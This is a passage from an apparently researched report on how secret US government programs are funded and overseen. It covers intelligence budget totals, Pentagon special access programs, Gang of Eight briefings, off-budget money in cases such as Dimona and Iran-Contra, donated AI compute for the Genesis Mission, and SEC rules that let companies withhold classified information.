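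The latest figures came out on 30 October 2026. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the national program in fiscal 2026 (ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*) and $30.9 billion for the military program (Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026)).

| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Combined |
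|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7 billion | $27.9 billion | $99.6 billion |
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026 | $78.1 billion | $30.9 billion | $109.0 billion |
| 2027 (requested) | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The combined total is incomplete because the military program leaves out some drones and other equipment whose main purpose is not intelligence, according to UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*. The Pentagon's request for the military program rose from $33.6 billion for 2026 to $50 billion for 2027, with no official public explanation of what the extra $16.4 billion would buy (Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret*).

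The public has seen a breakdown of the total once. In August 2013 the *Washington Post* reported on a secret 178-page summary of the 2013 request, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The request was for $52.6 billion for the national program, including $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the NRO. The *Post* withheld many details after consulting officials, but reported that the agencies had serious gaps in their knowledge of North Korea's nuclear and missile programs.

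### Does a total help an enemy?

Officials who opposed publication argued mainly that a series of figures would be revealing, and rarely claimed that a single figure would expose a spy or a satellite. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a court in the 1990s that the difference between one year's appropriation and the next year's request would show foreign governments how the administration judged its intelligence agencies. A sharp rise might suggest an expensive new system and prompt a rival to look for it. Opponents also feared that publishing one figure would lead to demands for others, until the details came out.

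The second fear has proved wrong so far. The government has published twenty years of national totals, but the figures for individual agencies remain secret. Each year's release comes with a refusal to disclose anything further, as in ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025).

Tenet's argument is harder to test, because a rival that learned something from the totals would not announce it, and American officials might keep the damage secret. The best evidence is that the Pentagon still publishes the military total, though it could stop at any time. When it released the $50 billion request, it again stated that the figure "does not jeopardize any classified activities" (Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*). If a 49 percent increase is safe to publish, a smaller one should be too. The 2013 leak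 included a list of what the agencies don't know about North Korea, which would be useful to North Korea, but no one could have worked out that list from the total.

The totals are of limited use to voters for the same reason. The national program grew by 6.7 percent in 2024, shrank by about 4 percent in 2025 and grew by 6.5 percent in 2026. A new secret program costing $4 billion a year would not stand out among changes of that size, and the whole U-2 contract would have been less than a thirtieth of one percent of the 2026 total.

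## Programs disclosed to only a few legislators

The published totals can't reveal a new program, so checking secret spending falls to the legislators whom officials brief. Two laws, one covering the Pentagon's special access programs and the other covering covert action abroad, let the executive limit that group to about a dozen people. Congress accepted this limit in both laws, though it wrote them to guarantee that somebody in the legislature would know.

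### How the Pentagon creates a special access program

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) lets Pentagon officials use special access when a statute requires it, or when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary classification rules are not enough. The department's companion instruction, *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), gives the steps for doing so.

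Suppose the Navy has found a way to make submarines much quieter. It asks the Pentagon's central office for special access programs to open a project, and the office assigns it a number. The Navy then has 45 days to submit a plan that describes the technology in plain language and explains why ordinary classification would not protect it and when the special protection should end. A working group from across the department reviews the plan. The deputy secretary of defense must approve any program that protects something "new and novel". If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project ends unless it has a waiver.

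The Pentagon groups its programs under broad headings called umbrellas and expects to create new ones rarely. Officials must notify the defense committees in writing at least 30 days before creating one. The instruction sets no such wait for adding a technology to an existing program, although the central office must tell the committees when the protected information changes. The Navy could therefore add its quiet submarine to a program that already covers submarines, which would give Congress less time to object.

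Officials also choose whether to admit that a program exists. The government confirms the existence of an acknowledged program but keeps the details secret, as it did with the B-2 bomber in the 1980s. It hides even the existence of an unacknowledged program from anyone without access, as it did with the F-117 stealth fighter until November 1988. The secretary of defense can also waive the normal reports to Congress on an unacknowledged program if he decides that they would harm national security.

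### Why Congress demanded reports

Until 1988 the Pentagon gave the committees information on special access programs mainly when they asked for it. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989) traces the change to rapid growth in spending and doubts about management. The House Armed Services Committee calculated that money for black programs had grown eightfold between 1981 and 1986. Much of the money went to the B-2 and a stealthy cruise missile, so officials were not necessarily hiding more programs, but a few legislators were approving billions of dollars that their colleagues could not debate. Some members also feared that the B-2 would repeat the troubles of the B-1B, an earlier bomber.

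In 1987 Pentagon inspectors reviewed 101 special access programs at 607 contractor sites. According to the House committee, they found a "significant number" of programs that were illegitimate or unknown to the officials who were supposed to police them. They had never inspected a quarter of the contractors' operations and had inspected another quarter only once. A Pentagon official called the finding about illegitimate programs "completely wrong", but the defense secretary set up a panel to review the problem and approved 40 of its 42 recommendations.

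Some of the cleared congressional staff argued that they reviewed secret programs more carefully than ordinary ones, a claim nobody outside the process could check. Les Aspin, the House committee's chairman, said the system had worked reasonably well, but he and the committee's senior Republican, William Dickinson, also argued that 70 percent of the money could be declassified without harm. In December 1987 Congress combined amendments by Representative Barbara Boxer and Senator Lowell Weicker into the first permanent law on reporting these programs.

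### What the law requires

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, requires the secretary of defense to tell the defense committees each March the total he is requesting for these programs. He must also describe each program's work and milestones, and give its past costs, estimated total cost and expected cost in each of the next several years.

A second annual report, due in February, must justify each new program and identify any existing program with similar technology or a similar mission. Without that comparison, two services could unknowingly pay for the same secret invention. In 1990 Congress barred new programs from starting until 30 days after the committees receive notice of them. This gives the committees time to object, though their approval isn't required.

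The annual reports may no longer be required. According to a note in one edition of the U.S. Code, a 2016 law ended the requirement at the end of 2021, although the Code's text still includes it. Unless Congress has restored the requirement, the committees' strongest right is to the 30-day notice. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction still directs officials to help report on the programs' status.

The waiver lets the secretary leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. He must decide case by case and give the omitted information and his reasons to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. On a plain reading, he cannot waive the 30-day wait.

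The Energy Department's rule is looser on this point. Congress first wrote one for the department in 1993 and replaced it in 1999 with a law covering the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads. The reporting duties are much the same, but *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, a section of the U.S. Code, also lets the agency's administrator waive the waiting period. The administrator must still inform the committees' leaders, but the work may have begun by then. Another section of the U.S. Code applies a similar system of reports and waivers to other agencies.

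### Counting the people who know

The statute allows up to twelve legislators to learn of a waived program. They are the two leaders of each of three bodies in each chamber: the Armed Services Committee, the Appropriations Committee and the Appropriations defense subcommittee. The number falls when one member leads both an Appropriations Committee and its subcommittee. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number at eight, the leaders of four committees.

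The Pentagon also gives access to the committees' staff directors and one security manager per committee. If each of the six bodies had a staff director for each party and a security manager, 30 people in Congress, including the legislators, could know about a waived program. For an intelligence program, the same count gives ten people from the two intelligence committees. Only the staff directors receive the papers that justify the budget request.

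By contrast, every member of a defense committee can have access to the ordinary special access programs in its jurisdiction. One staff member from each party may also see all of them. Members' personal aides may not see any special access programs, waived or not.

The twelve are better placed than the seven leaders of 1944, who were told about the bomb without staff and had no legal right to be told. But the twelve make up only about 2 percent of Congress and are the members most likely to have supported the program's budget before.

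### The A-12

The Navy's A-12 Avenger II shows that overseers can have access to a program and still not learn that it is failing. The A-12 was a carrier-based stealth attack plane, first called the Advanced Tactical Aircraft. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it under a fixed-price contract worth up to about $4.8 billion.

In the 1987 act, Congress had specifically required regular cost reports on the A-12, and by 1989, Maroni notes, the Pentagon was letting any member of Congress who asked see data on the plane. In April 1990, after reviewing the department's main aircraft programs, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 should continue. About five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy that the plane would be late and cost more than the contract's ceiling, and that they could not absorb the loss.

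The Navy asked one of its lawyers, Chester Paul Beach, to investigate. He found that the contractors' cost data had shown signs of serious overruns before Cheney testified, and that the program's managers had preferred more hopeful estimates. Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem", in which officials were reluctant to pass bad news upward. Special access probably made bad news easier to hold back, because fewer independent cost analysts could see and challenge the figures. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since the B-1B had run into trouble without such tight secrecy.

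Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991, saying that nobody could tell him how much more it would cost. The Navy, which had received no aircraft, demanded about $1.35 billion back from the contractors. They replied that the government had learned from the F-117 and the B-2 how hard it was to build stealth aircraft and had not shared what it knew. If they were right, secrecy between programs contributed to the A-12's failure. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that courts could not settle the question without exposing state secrets, and left both sides as they were before the lawsuit. The two sides settled in 2014.

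### The Gang of Eight

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets a separate procedure for covert action, meaning secret efforts to influence conditions abroad without revealing the American role. The president must approve each action in a written finding, normally before it begins, and report the finding to both intelligence committees. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" he may tell only the Gang of Eight and any other congressional leaders he chooses. If he gives no advance notice at all, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited.

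In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees, rather than the president, decide when to limit a briefing. The White House threatened a veto, and the House eventually accepted milder changes from the Senate (Congressional Research Service, 2013). Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for a limited briefing. Every 180 days he must either open the finding to the full committees or explain again why he can't. He must also tell the other committee members that a limited briefing has taken place and give them a general description of its subject.

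| | Waived special access program | Gang of Eight briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Secret military technology or operations | Covert action abroad |
| Who limits access | Secretary of defense | President |
| Legislators informed | Up to 12 on the defense committees | 8, plus any leaders the president adds |
| What other committee members learn | No notice required by section 119 | A general description |
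| Review | Yearly, inside the Pentagon | Every 180 days, by the president |

Members outside the Gang of Eight therefore know that a secret exists and can ask their leaders about it, unlike most members of a defense committee when the secretary waives a program's reports.

### Stellar Wind

In October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect certain international calls and emails of people in the United States without court warrants. The program, code-named Stellar Wind, also collected records of other communications in bulk. That month, officials began briefing the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate intelligence committees, and they later briefed some party leaders. Most committee members learned of the program from the New York Times in December 2005.

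The administration had used the Gang of Eight model for a program that was probably not covert action. The statute's definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, and the law requires officials to keep the full intelligence committees informed of those. In January 2006 an analyst at the Congressional Research Service concluded that briefing so few members appeared inconsistent with the law. The law's allowance for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which defenders could cite, is a weak reason to exclude whole committees that Congress created to keep such secrets. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2010), a Congressional Research Service report, records that intelligence chiefs later criticized the use of such briefings for matters other than covert action.

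After a briefing on 17 July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", could not consult staff or counsel, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, which Congress was then moving to close. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms and released the letter after the Times story.

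Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, was unimpressed, saying that senators had real tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Rockefeller could indeed have pressed harder in private or tried to block money, but he could not have explained to other senators why they should join him. He also could not get an independent legal opinion, which he badly needed because the main dispute about the program was whether it was lawful.

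That dispute nearly ended part of the program in March 2004, when the Justice Department refused to certify it as legal. The White House called in congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, who was the president's counsel at the time of the meeting, testified in 2007 that the consensus had been to continue. Rockefeller and two other Democrats who were present, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, disputed this. Gonzales had written notes on the meeting some days afterward, but the two sides had no record they both accepted.

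### What a briefed member can do

The officials who run Gang of Eight briefings have generally barred members from taking notes or bringing staff, though neither statute forbids taking notes. A member can still write down an objection afterward, as Rockefeller did. His letter did not change the program, but it later showed that a member could be briefed without consenting. The law now requires the president to record which members he informed and when, but not what they said.

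Legislators can get expert advice more easily on a waived military program than on one disclosed only to the Gang of Eight, because staff directors know about the waived program. But a staff director may know little about sonar or encryption, and bringing in a specialist requires approval from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. The Gang of Eight law does not guarantee that any staff will be told. Members can question the briefers, but the briefers usually work for the agency that runs the program.

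For a briefed legislator, telling colleagues is the hardest step. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A chamber can still punish its own members, and officials may stop confiding in one who talks. The Senate Intelligence Committee has a procedure for seeking disclosure against the president's wishes, but it starts with a committee vote, so a member of the Gang of Eight would first have to tell the committee the secret.

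Briefed members' greatest power is over money. Intelligence agencies may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funding, and the chairs who learn of waived programs also write the bills that pay for them. They can cut a line in the classified annex without explaining it in public, but they need other members' votes to sustain the cut. In 2004 Rockefeller and several Democratic colleagues refused to sign an intelligence bill because it funded a program they considered wasteful. Senator Ron Wyden criticized the program's cost on the Senate floor without saying what it was, and newspapers identified it as a stealthy spy satellite. The Senate committee had already opposed the satellite, but other committees had kept it funded.

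### Limits on briefings in 2025 and 2026

These procedures depend on officials being willing to talk to Congress, and in 2025 the Trump administration began restricting what they could say. In June, after American planes bombed nuclear sites in Iran, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees complained that nobody had told them beforehand, although Republican leaders had received notice. Days later an early intelligence assessment of the damage leaked to the press, and the White House said it would share less classified information with Congress.

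In a memo on 15 October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered Pentagon personnel to clear their official communications with Congress through the department's legislative affairs office. Until then the services and agencies had largely managed their own contacts. Hegseth and Feinberg warned that unauthorized contacts, even well-intentioned ones, could undermine the department's legislative goals. A Pentagon spokesman described the change as an internal review of how the department communicates.

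The new order changed less for special access programs, because the 2024 instruction already required officials to coordinate any briefing with the central office. It had more effect on the work around those programs. Committee aides often learn that a program is in trouble when an engineer or budget officer mentions a delay, and the order gave such people a reason to say nothing.

A December 2021 law may limit how far the Pentagon can go. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* bars the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from any action that has the effect of limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. A rule about who must approve a conversation probably does not break that law by itself. If the legislative office used the rule to refuse or stall a briefing, the committees would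 have a strong complaint, but the section sets no penalty.

Legislators have other ways to apply pressure. Since September 2025 the military had been attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, and Democrats complained that officials had left them out of a briefing. In December Congress used the annual defense authorization act to withhold a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the committees unedited video of the strikes. Legislators could do this because the strikes were public knowledge. Attaching the same condition to a waived program would have revealed the program's existence to the rest of Congress.

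In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, without advance notice to congressional leaders. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials could not tell Congress about that kind of mission beforehand, and Trump said that Congress leaks. According to the White House, Rubio called the Gang of Eight before the strikes on Iran at the end of February and reached seven of them. The covert action law probably did not require notice in either case, because it does not apply to traditional military activities.

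## Money that bypasses the legislature

Legislators who learn of a secret program can threaten to cut its funding, but the threat fails if officials can pay for it some other way. Off-budget money, such as gifts, foreign payments or trading profits, reaches a program without a vote of the legislature. A black-budget program still depends on Congress for money, unlike one funded by a foreign king's gift, since even the CIA's contingency reserve begins as an appropriation.

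Off-budget money can also undo decisions that legislators made openly. Suppose an agency asks Congress for $200 million for a laboratory and gets $50 million. Congress has decided that the laboratory should be small. If the agency collects the other $150 million from donors, it has overruled Congress, even if the donors are honest and the laboratory does good work. Donors may want something in return, and legislators can't ask about that if they don't know about the gift.

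### What American law forbids

Federal agencies may not add to their appropriations from other sources without Congress's permission. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) calls this the rule against augmentation and derives it from several laws rather than a single statute.

The 1849 law known as the Miscellaneous Receipts Act sends government receipts to the Treasury, and only an appropriation can get the money out again. The Anti-Deficiency Act caps what agencies spend and bars them from accepting voluntary services, with exceptions for emergencies. It carries criminal penalties, though no official is known to have been prosecuted under it. Another criminal law bars outsiders from paying federal employees for their official work. In 1923 a jewelers' association offered to pay a customs agent's salary for a year if he investigated only jewelry smuggling, and the Comptroller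 General, who heads GAO, ruled the offer improper.

These laws have exceptions. Agencies can keep refunds of overpayments and any receipts that a statute lets them keep. Anyone may give money to the United States, and the gift goes into the general fund unless a statute lets an agency keep it for its own use. Many agencies have such a statute, and Congress keeps more control under some than under others. Under one, the Pentagon can accept money from any person or foreign government but cannot spend it until an appropriations act says so. Allied governments pledged about $54 billion toward the 1991 Gulf War and made some of their contributions under this law, so Congress kept its vote over spending that money.

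Other gift laws are looser. In 1980 GAO reported that 41 agencies had received $21.6 million in gifts the previous year, and warned that gifts dilute congressional oversight because they bypass the appropriations process. The sum was tiny by federal standards, which may explain why Congress tolerated the exception.

### Private donors and the Dimona reactor

In late 1957 or early 1958, Israel began building a reactor with French help near Dimona, in the Negev desert, which became the center of its nuclear weapons program. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion appealed to Jewish donors abroad for money, and Abraham Feinberg, an American businessman, led the fundraising. Some 25 millionaires gave about $40 million over two years from the end of 1958, according to the journalist Michael Karpin, quoted in The National Interest's *The Inside Story of How Israel Built Nuclear Weapons*. Hogan (2010) traces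 the donations to Canada, London, Paris and Wall Street.

Karpin doubts that Ben-Gurion would have made the deal with France without these donors. Shimon Peres, the defense official who ran the project, wrote in his memoirs that donations covered half the cost of the reactor. The donations covered a smaller share of the whole project. President Eisenhower guessed in December 1960 that the project might cost $100 million to $200 million, which would put the donors' share at 20 to 40 percent. The basis of his guess is unclear, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*.

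West Germany may have paid much more. In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the government in Bonn had secretly lent Israel 140 million to 160 million marks a year between 1961 and 1973, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany 'secretly financed' much of Israel’s Dimona nuclear project, report claims*. The loans totaled nearly 2 billion marks, or very roughly $500 million at 1960s exchange rates. A 1989 agreement reportedly turned them into a gift in practice. If Haaretz is right, private donors mattered mostly at the start, when Ben-Gurion had to commit to the reactor before the German money arrived.

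The fundraising did not expose Dimona, but American U-2 planes photographed the site, and newspapers reported the story in December 1960. On 19 December Eisenhower met his advisers to agree on a policy before the publicity grew. Two days later Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the country was building a reactor for peaceful research. American officials did not believe him, since Israel already had a research reactor. Most Knesset members thus learned of the project about three years after construction began, and Ben-Gurion gave them a false account of its purpose.

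### Brazil's Delta accounts

While Brazil's armed forces ran the country from 1964 to 1985, they started what Brazilians call the parallel program, a set of secret nuclear projects outside the official power program. The navy's project went furthest. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the navy worked with IPEN, a research institute in São Paulo, to build a small uranium enrichment plant there and the first part of a larger one at the navy's Aramar research center.

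Brazilian officials paid for the program through secret bank accounts code-named Delta. The money seems to have been the state's own, unlike the donations for Dimona, but it bypassed the budget that legislators saw. The accounts stayed secret for two years after military rule ended, until Tania Malheiros exposed them in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* in 1987 and Brazil's Congress opened an investigation. WISE's *Does Brazil have the Bomb?* (1994), a summary of her later book, gives no total for the accounts.

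Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes and required Congress to approve it. On 17 September 1990 President Fernando Collor de Mello closed a test site that the air force had secretly prepared at its Cachimbo base, in the Amazon region.

Specialists still disagree about what the program was for. Malheiros claimed that Brazil had enriched uranium to 93 percent, a level suitable for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil's Nuclear History* mentions only small amounts at 20 percent, and the Carnegie Endowment says neither navy plant is believed to have produced bomb material. The lower figure is more likely, and Malheiros avoided firm conclusions about a weapon. Arms Control Wonk reported in 2014 that Brazil's political and technical elites were still debating whether the country had a weapons program. An ordinary budget request would have given specialists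 better evidence, because officials would have had to state a purpose and defend it.

### Foreign gifts and arms profits in Iran-Contra

The best-known American case is the Reagan administration's support for the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The case did not involve developing technology. Congress capped aid to the Contras at $24 million for fiscal 1984, and in October 1984 it barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency involved in intelligence from spending money to support their war. Officials on the president's National Security Council staff, chiefly Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, kept the rebels supplied anyway.

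They first sought money from foreign governments. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million in 1984 and 1985, and Taiwan gave $2 million. Brunei paid $10 million, but the money went to a stranger's Swiss bank account because North's office had swapped two digits of the account number. In June 1984, Secretary of State George Shultz had warned colleagues of a view within the administration that seeking such money could be an impeachable offense.

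The other source was secret sales of American weapons to Iran. Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and his business partner Albert Hakim ran a network of companies that bought arms from the government and resold them at a higher price. In February 1986 the network received $10 million for 1,000 antitank missiles and paid the CIA about $3.7 million for them. Congressional investigators calculated that the sales to Iran left a surplus of about $16 million, of which at least $3.8 million went to the Contras.

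Two unrelated events exposed the network. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons, and a crew member, Eugene Hasenfus, survived and described the operation. A month later a Lebanese magazine reported the dealings with Iran. Justice Department lawyers investigating the arms sales then found a memo in North's office about using the profits for the Contras, and Attorney General Edwin Meese announced the diversion on 25 November.

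North's defenders argued that the ban did not cover the National Security Council staff, and that Congress cannot use its control of money to stop a president from talking to foreign governments. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, signed a minority report that made much of this argument. The argument has some force for the Saudi gifts, because that money never belonged to the United States, but little for the missile sales. The missiles were government property, and private sellers acting for the government kept most of the price. If they received the money "for the Government," the 1849 law required them to deposit it in the Treasury.

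The courts never settled the main question. Juries convicted North and his superior, John Poindexter, who later ran Total Information Awareness. Appeals judges overturned both verdicts because the two men had testified to Congress under immunity, and that testimony might have influenced witnesses. Hakim pleaded guilty to supplementing North's salary, under the same law that covered the jewelers' offer.

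The method matters for technology programs because it could have become permanent. North testified that William Casey, the CIA's director, wanted a standing organization that could pay for its own secret operations, though Casey had died by then and could not respond. A bomb factory would struggle to fund itself because it can't sell bombs openly. But frontier AI developers already have commercial revenue, and a government that secretly controlled one could in principle use that money to pay for work its legislature had refused to fund.

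In 1991 Congress tightened the law on covert action. The president must now state in a written finding whether anyone outside the U.S. government will help pay for the operation. Intelligence agencies may spend money that Congress did not appropriate only if they report the activity to congressional committees under agreed procedures.

### Private cover, public money

Officials can also use a private company to hide a program that Congress is paying for. In the early 1970s the CIA built the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship designed to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from more than three miles down in the Pacific. The billionaire Howard Hughes let the agency use his name, and the cover story was that his company would mine minerals from the seabed. In 1974 the ship raised part of the submarine, but most of it broke away. Reporters learned of the project after a burglary at a Hughes office,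 and it became public in early 1975.

Taxpayers paid for the ship, with Hughes providing the cover, and later accounts put the amount at several hundred million dollars. Appropriators could have cut the funding if they had known about the ship and disliked it. The U-2 program worked in a similar way, with Lockheed building planes for the CIA. Claims that contractors have used reimbursed research money for hidden programs raise a different problem, because the money may be public even though no appropriator approved the work.

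### Gifts to the government in 2025 and 2026

On 23 October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Pentagon accepted an anonymous gift of $130 million toward military pay. The gift equaled 2 percent of the $6.5 billion the administration had just used to make payroll, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon accepts $130 million donation to help pay the military* (2025). The New Republic's *The Shady Right-Wing Billionaire Who Just Helped Pay Military Salaries* reports that the New York Times identified the donor as Timothy Mellon, an heir and major contributor to Trump's campaign.

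The Pentagon said it had used its general gift authority, but Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Received $130 Million Anonymous Gift to Pay Troops* (2025) reported that the Pentagon might not legally be able to spend the money on pay. That authority mainly covers gifts to institutions such as military schools and hospitals, and gifts to help wounded service members. The broader law that the Pentagon used for the Gulf War would not have helped, because it requires an appropriations act before the money can be spent, and Congress had not passed one. Budget experts told reporters that the plan violated the Anti-Deficiency Act. The gift was too small to end the president's dependence on Congress for funding, but if it was lawful, a larger one would be too.

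Trump also relied on donors for a White House ballroom that will cost $400 million. In August 2026 an appeals court held that private money did not remove the need for Congress's approval, Columbia Gorge News reports. The judges wrote that the decision to build was "not a matter for Executive self-help" (JURIST's *Appeals court blocks White House ballroom, says only Congress can authorize it* (2026)). On 31 August the Supreme Court let construction continue, apparently by five votes to four. The majority found that the preservation group that had sued probably had no standing, the same obstacle that defeated Richardson in 1974, and did not rule on whether the project was legal. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, called the ballroom "likely unlawful" (Associated Press' *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump’s $400 million ballroom* (2026)).

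Some of the ballroom money came through a National Park Service account for park donations. The Interior Department expected the account to receive $50 million in September 2026, but it took in $347 million, and its financial reports named neither the source nor the purpose of the extra money. The account had received about $790 million since Trump's return to office, according to The Daily Beast's *Mystery $300M Windfall Exposed in Trump’s Go-To Fund*. Known donors to Trump's Washington projects include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The ballroom dispute reached the courts because the public could see the construction beside the White House, but nobody would see a classified project funded through a similar account.

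### Donated compute for the Genesis Mission

AI companies can support government programs with more than money. The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is an open Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that industry partners have committed a combined $2.5 billion in chips and processing time, access to models, tokens (the small units of text by which companies meter model use) and other help.

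Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion to fund the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Meanwhile, the department is running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

The companies' figure of $2.5 billion is more than five times the Senate's ceiling, but it probably overstates what they are giving up. If they counted tokens at list price, the contribution cost them much less to provide. The department is not hiding the help from Congress. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has been demonstrating it to the relevant committees and asking them for more money. Still, Congress chose a modest size for this program, and donated compute lets it grow beyond that.

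Whether such help is lawful depends on what the company gets back and what the agency does with it. Suppose an AI company offers a national laboratory $100 million worth of computing time. GAO defines a gift as a transfer of ownership in property with nothing given in return. Computing time transfers no ownership, but GAO has held that an agency with the power to accept gifts can also borrow equipment free of charge for particular government work. The Energy Department has that power under a 1992 provision that lets the secretary accept "equipment, and other contributions" from private sources (U.S. Code's *Availability of appropriations for Department of Energy*), which is probably broad enough to cover computing time and tokens. An older provision, written for the department's predecessor, requires gifts of money to go through the Treasury but lets the agency's head decide how to spend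 them.

If the laboratory gives the company scientific data to train on in exchange, the arrangement is a contract, whatever the two sides call it. GAO once ruled that a fee for filming in a national park did not become a gift because the agency treated it as one. Congress allows such exchanges under cooperative research agreements, in which companies contribute equipment, staff or money to a laboratory's work. But a promise to buy the company's services later could commit money that Congress has not appropriated, which the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids.

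The same computing time could be an improper augmentation at an agency without gift power. In 1991 GAO let the Interstate Commerce Commission accept computers from transport companies so that staff could read the price lists the companies filed electronically. It advised the commission to make sure staff did not use them for other work, such as word processing. By the same reasoning, a regulator might use a company's terminal to inspect its AI model but not to write the regulator's own reports. GAO acknowledges in its manual that its rulings on free services are not entirely consistent. It points out that whether you give someone money for a car wash or wash the car for free, the owner has money left to spend on something else.

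Donated computing time, unlike a gift of money, may leave no record in the Treasury. If a company ran its models for an agency's classified project without charge, auditors would find no appropriation, deposit or transfer to question, though the company's own accounts might show the cost. An intelligence agency would still have to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of significant activities. But the 1991 rule on money that Congress did not appropriate applies to "funds," and an agency lawyer could argue that computing time is not funds.

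## What public companies may leave out of their reports

A company that gives an agency free computing time or builds it a secret aircraft has to account for the cost. If the company sells shares to the public, part of that accounting appears in the reports it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Anyone can read these reports, including a senator whom officials have declined to brief. But companies must leave classified information out of them, and an agency can release a company from its duty to keep accurate books.

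### The duty to report

Section 13 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) requires companies that register their securities with the SEC to file annual and quarterly reports. The SEC decides what the reports must contain and may require independent accountants to certify the annual ones.

A company does not have to tell investors everything it knows. Much depends on whether a fact is material. Under the usual test, which the Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court held that shareholders cannot use the SEC's ban on misleading statements to sue over pure silence, though they can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because the company left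 something out.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $30 million of it by making parts for a secret satellite. It can probably leave the satellite out of its reports. If it tells investors that it has no government customers, it has lied, though the lie may be too small to matter in court.

### Two rules against publishing secrets

Some secret contracts are large enough to be material to investors, and two SEC rules cover them. Rule 0-6, *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, bars classified information from the reports and proxy statements that companies file under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Rule 171 does the same for documents used to sell new shares, such as a prospectus. Both rules override any disclosure requirement that conflicts with them.

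The eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* gives the procedure under Rule 171, which dates from 1968. For example, a satellite maker that wants to sell shares and gets a third of its income from a secret contract must send any passage about the contract to the agency that runs the program before filing it with the SEC. If the agency replies in writing that the information is classified, or that it has not yet decided whether it is, the company leaves out the passage and files the agency's statement instead. If the agency clears a vaguer version, such as one that gives the sum without the purpose, the company can publish that version, and the agency confirms to the SEC that disclosing it is safe.

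This procedure protects the company, which may rely on the agency's statement. It also lets the agency that wants the secret kept decide what investors can read. The SEC may guard sensitive information while the agency decides, but the rule doesn't let the SEC overrule the agency. Nobody has to tell Congress that anything has been left out.

The rules allow companies to withhold information but not to lie. Neither rule would have excused one of Howard Hughes's companies if it had used the *Glomar Explorer* cover story to sell shares to the public.

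### Permission to keep inaccurate books

Congress created a separate exemption for bookkeeping in a law against bribery, the *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*. The act banned American companies from bribing foreign officials. Because companies had hidden bribes in false accounts, it also required public companies to keep records that "accurately and fairly reflect" their transactions and to maintain controls over who can authorize payments.

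Under these requirements, a public company working on a secret program could have broken the law by disguising a payment like the CIA's U-2 check in its books. *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), a draft amendment from that April, explained that without an exemption, a company arguably could not keep a sensitive national security matter out of its books or from its accountants.

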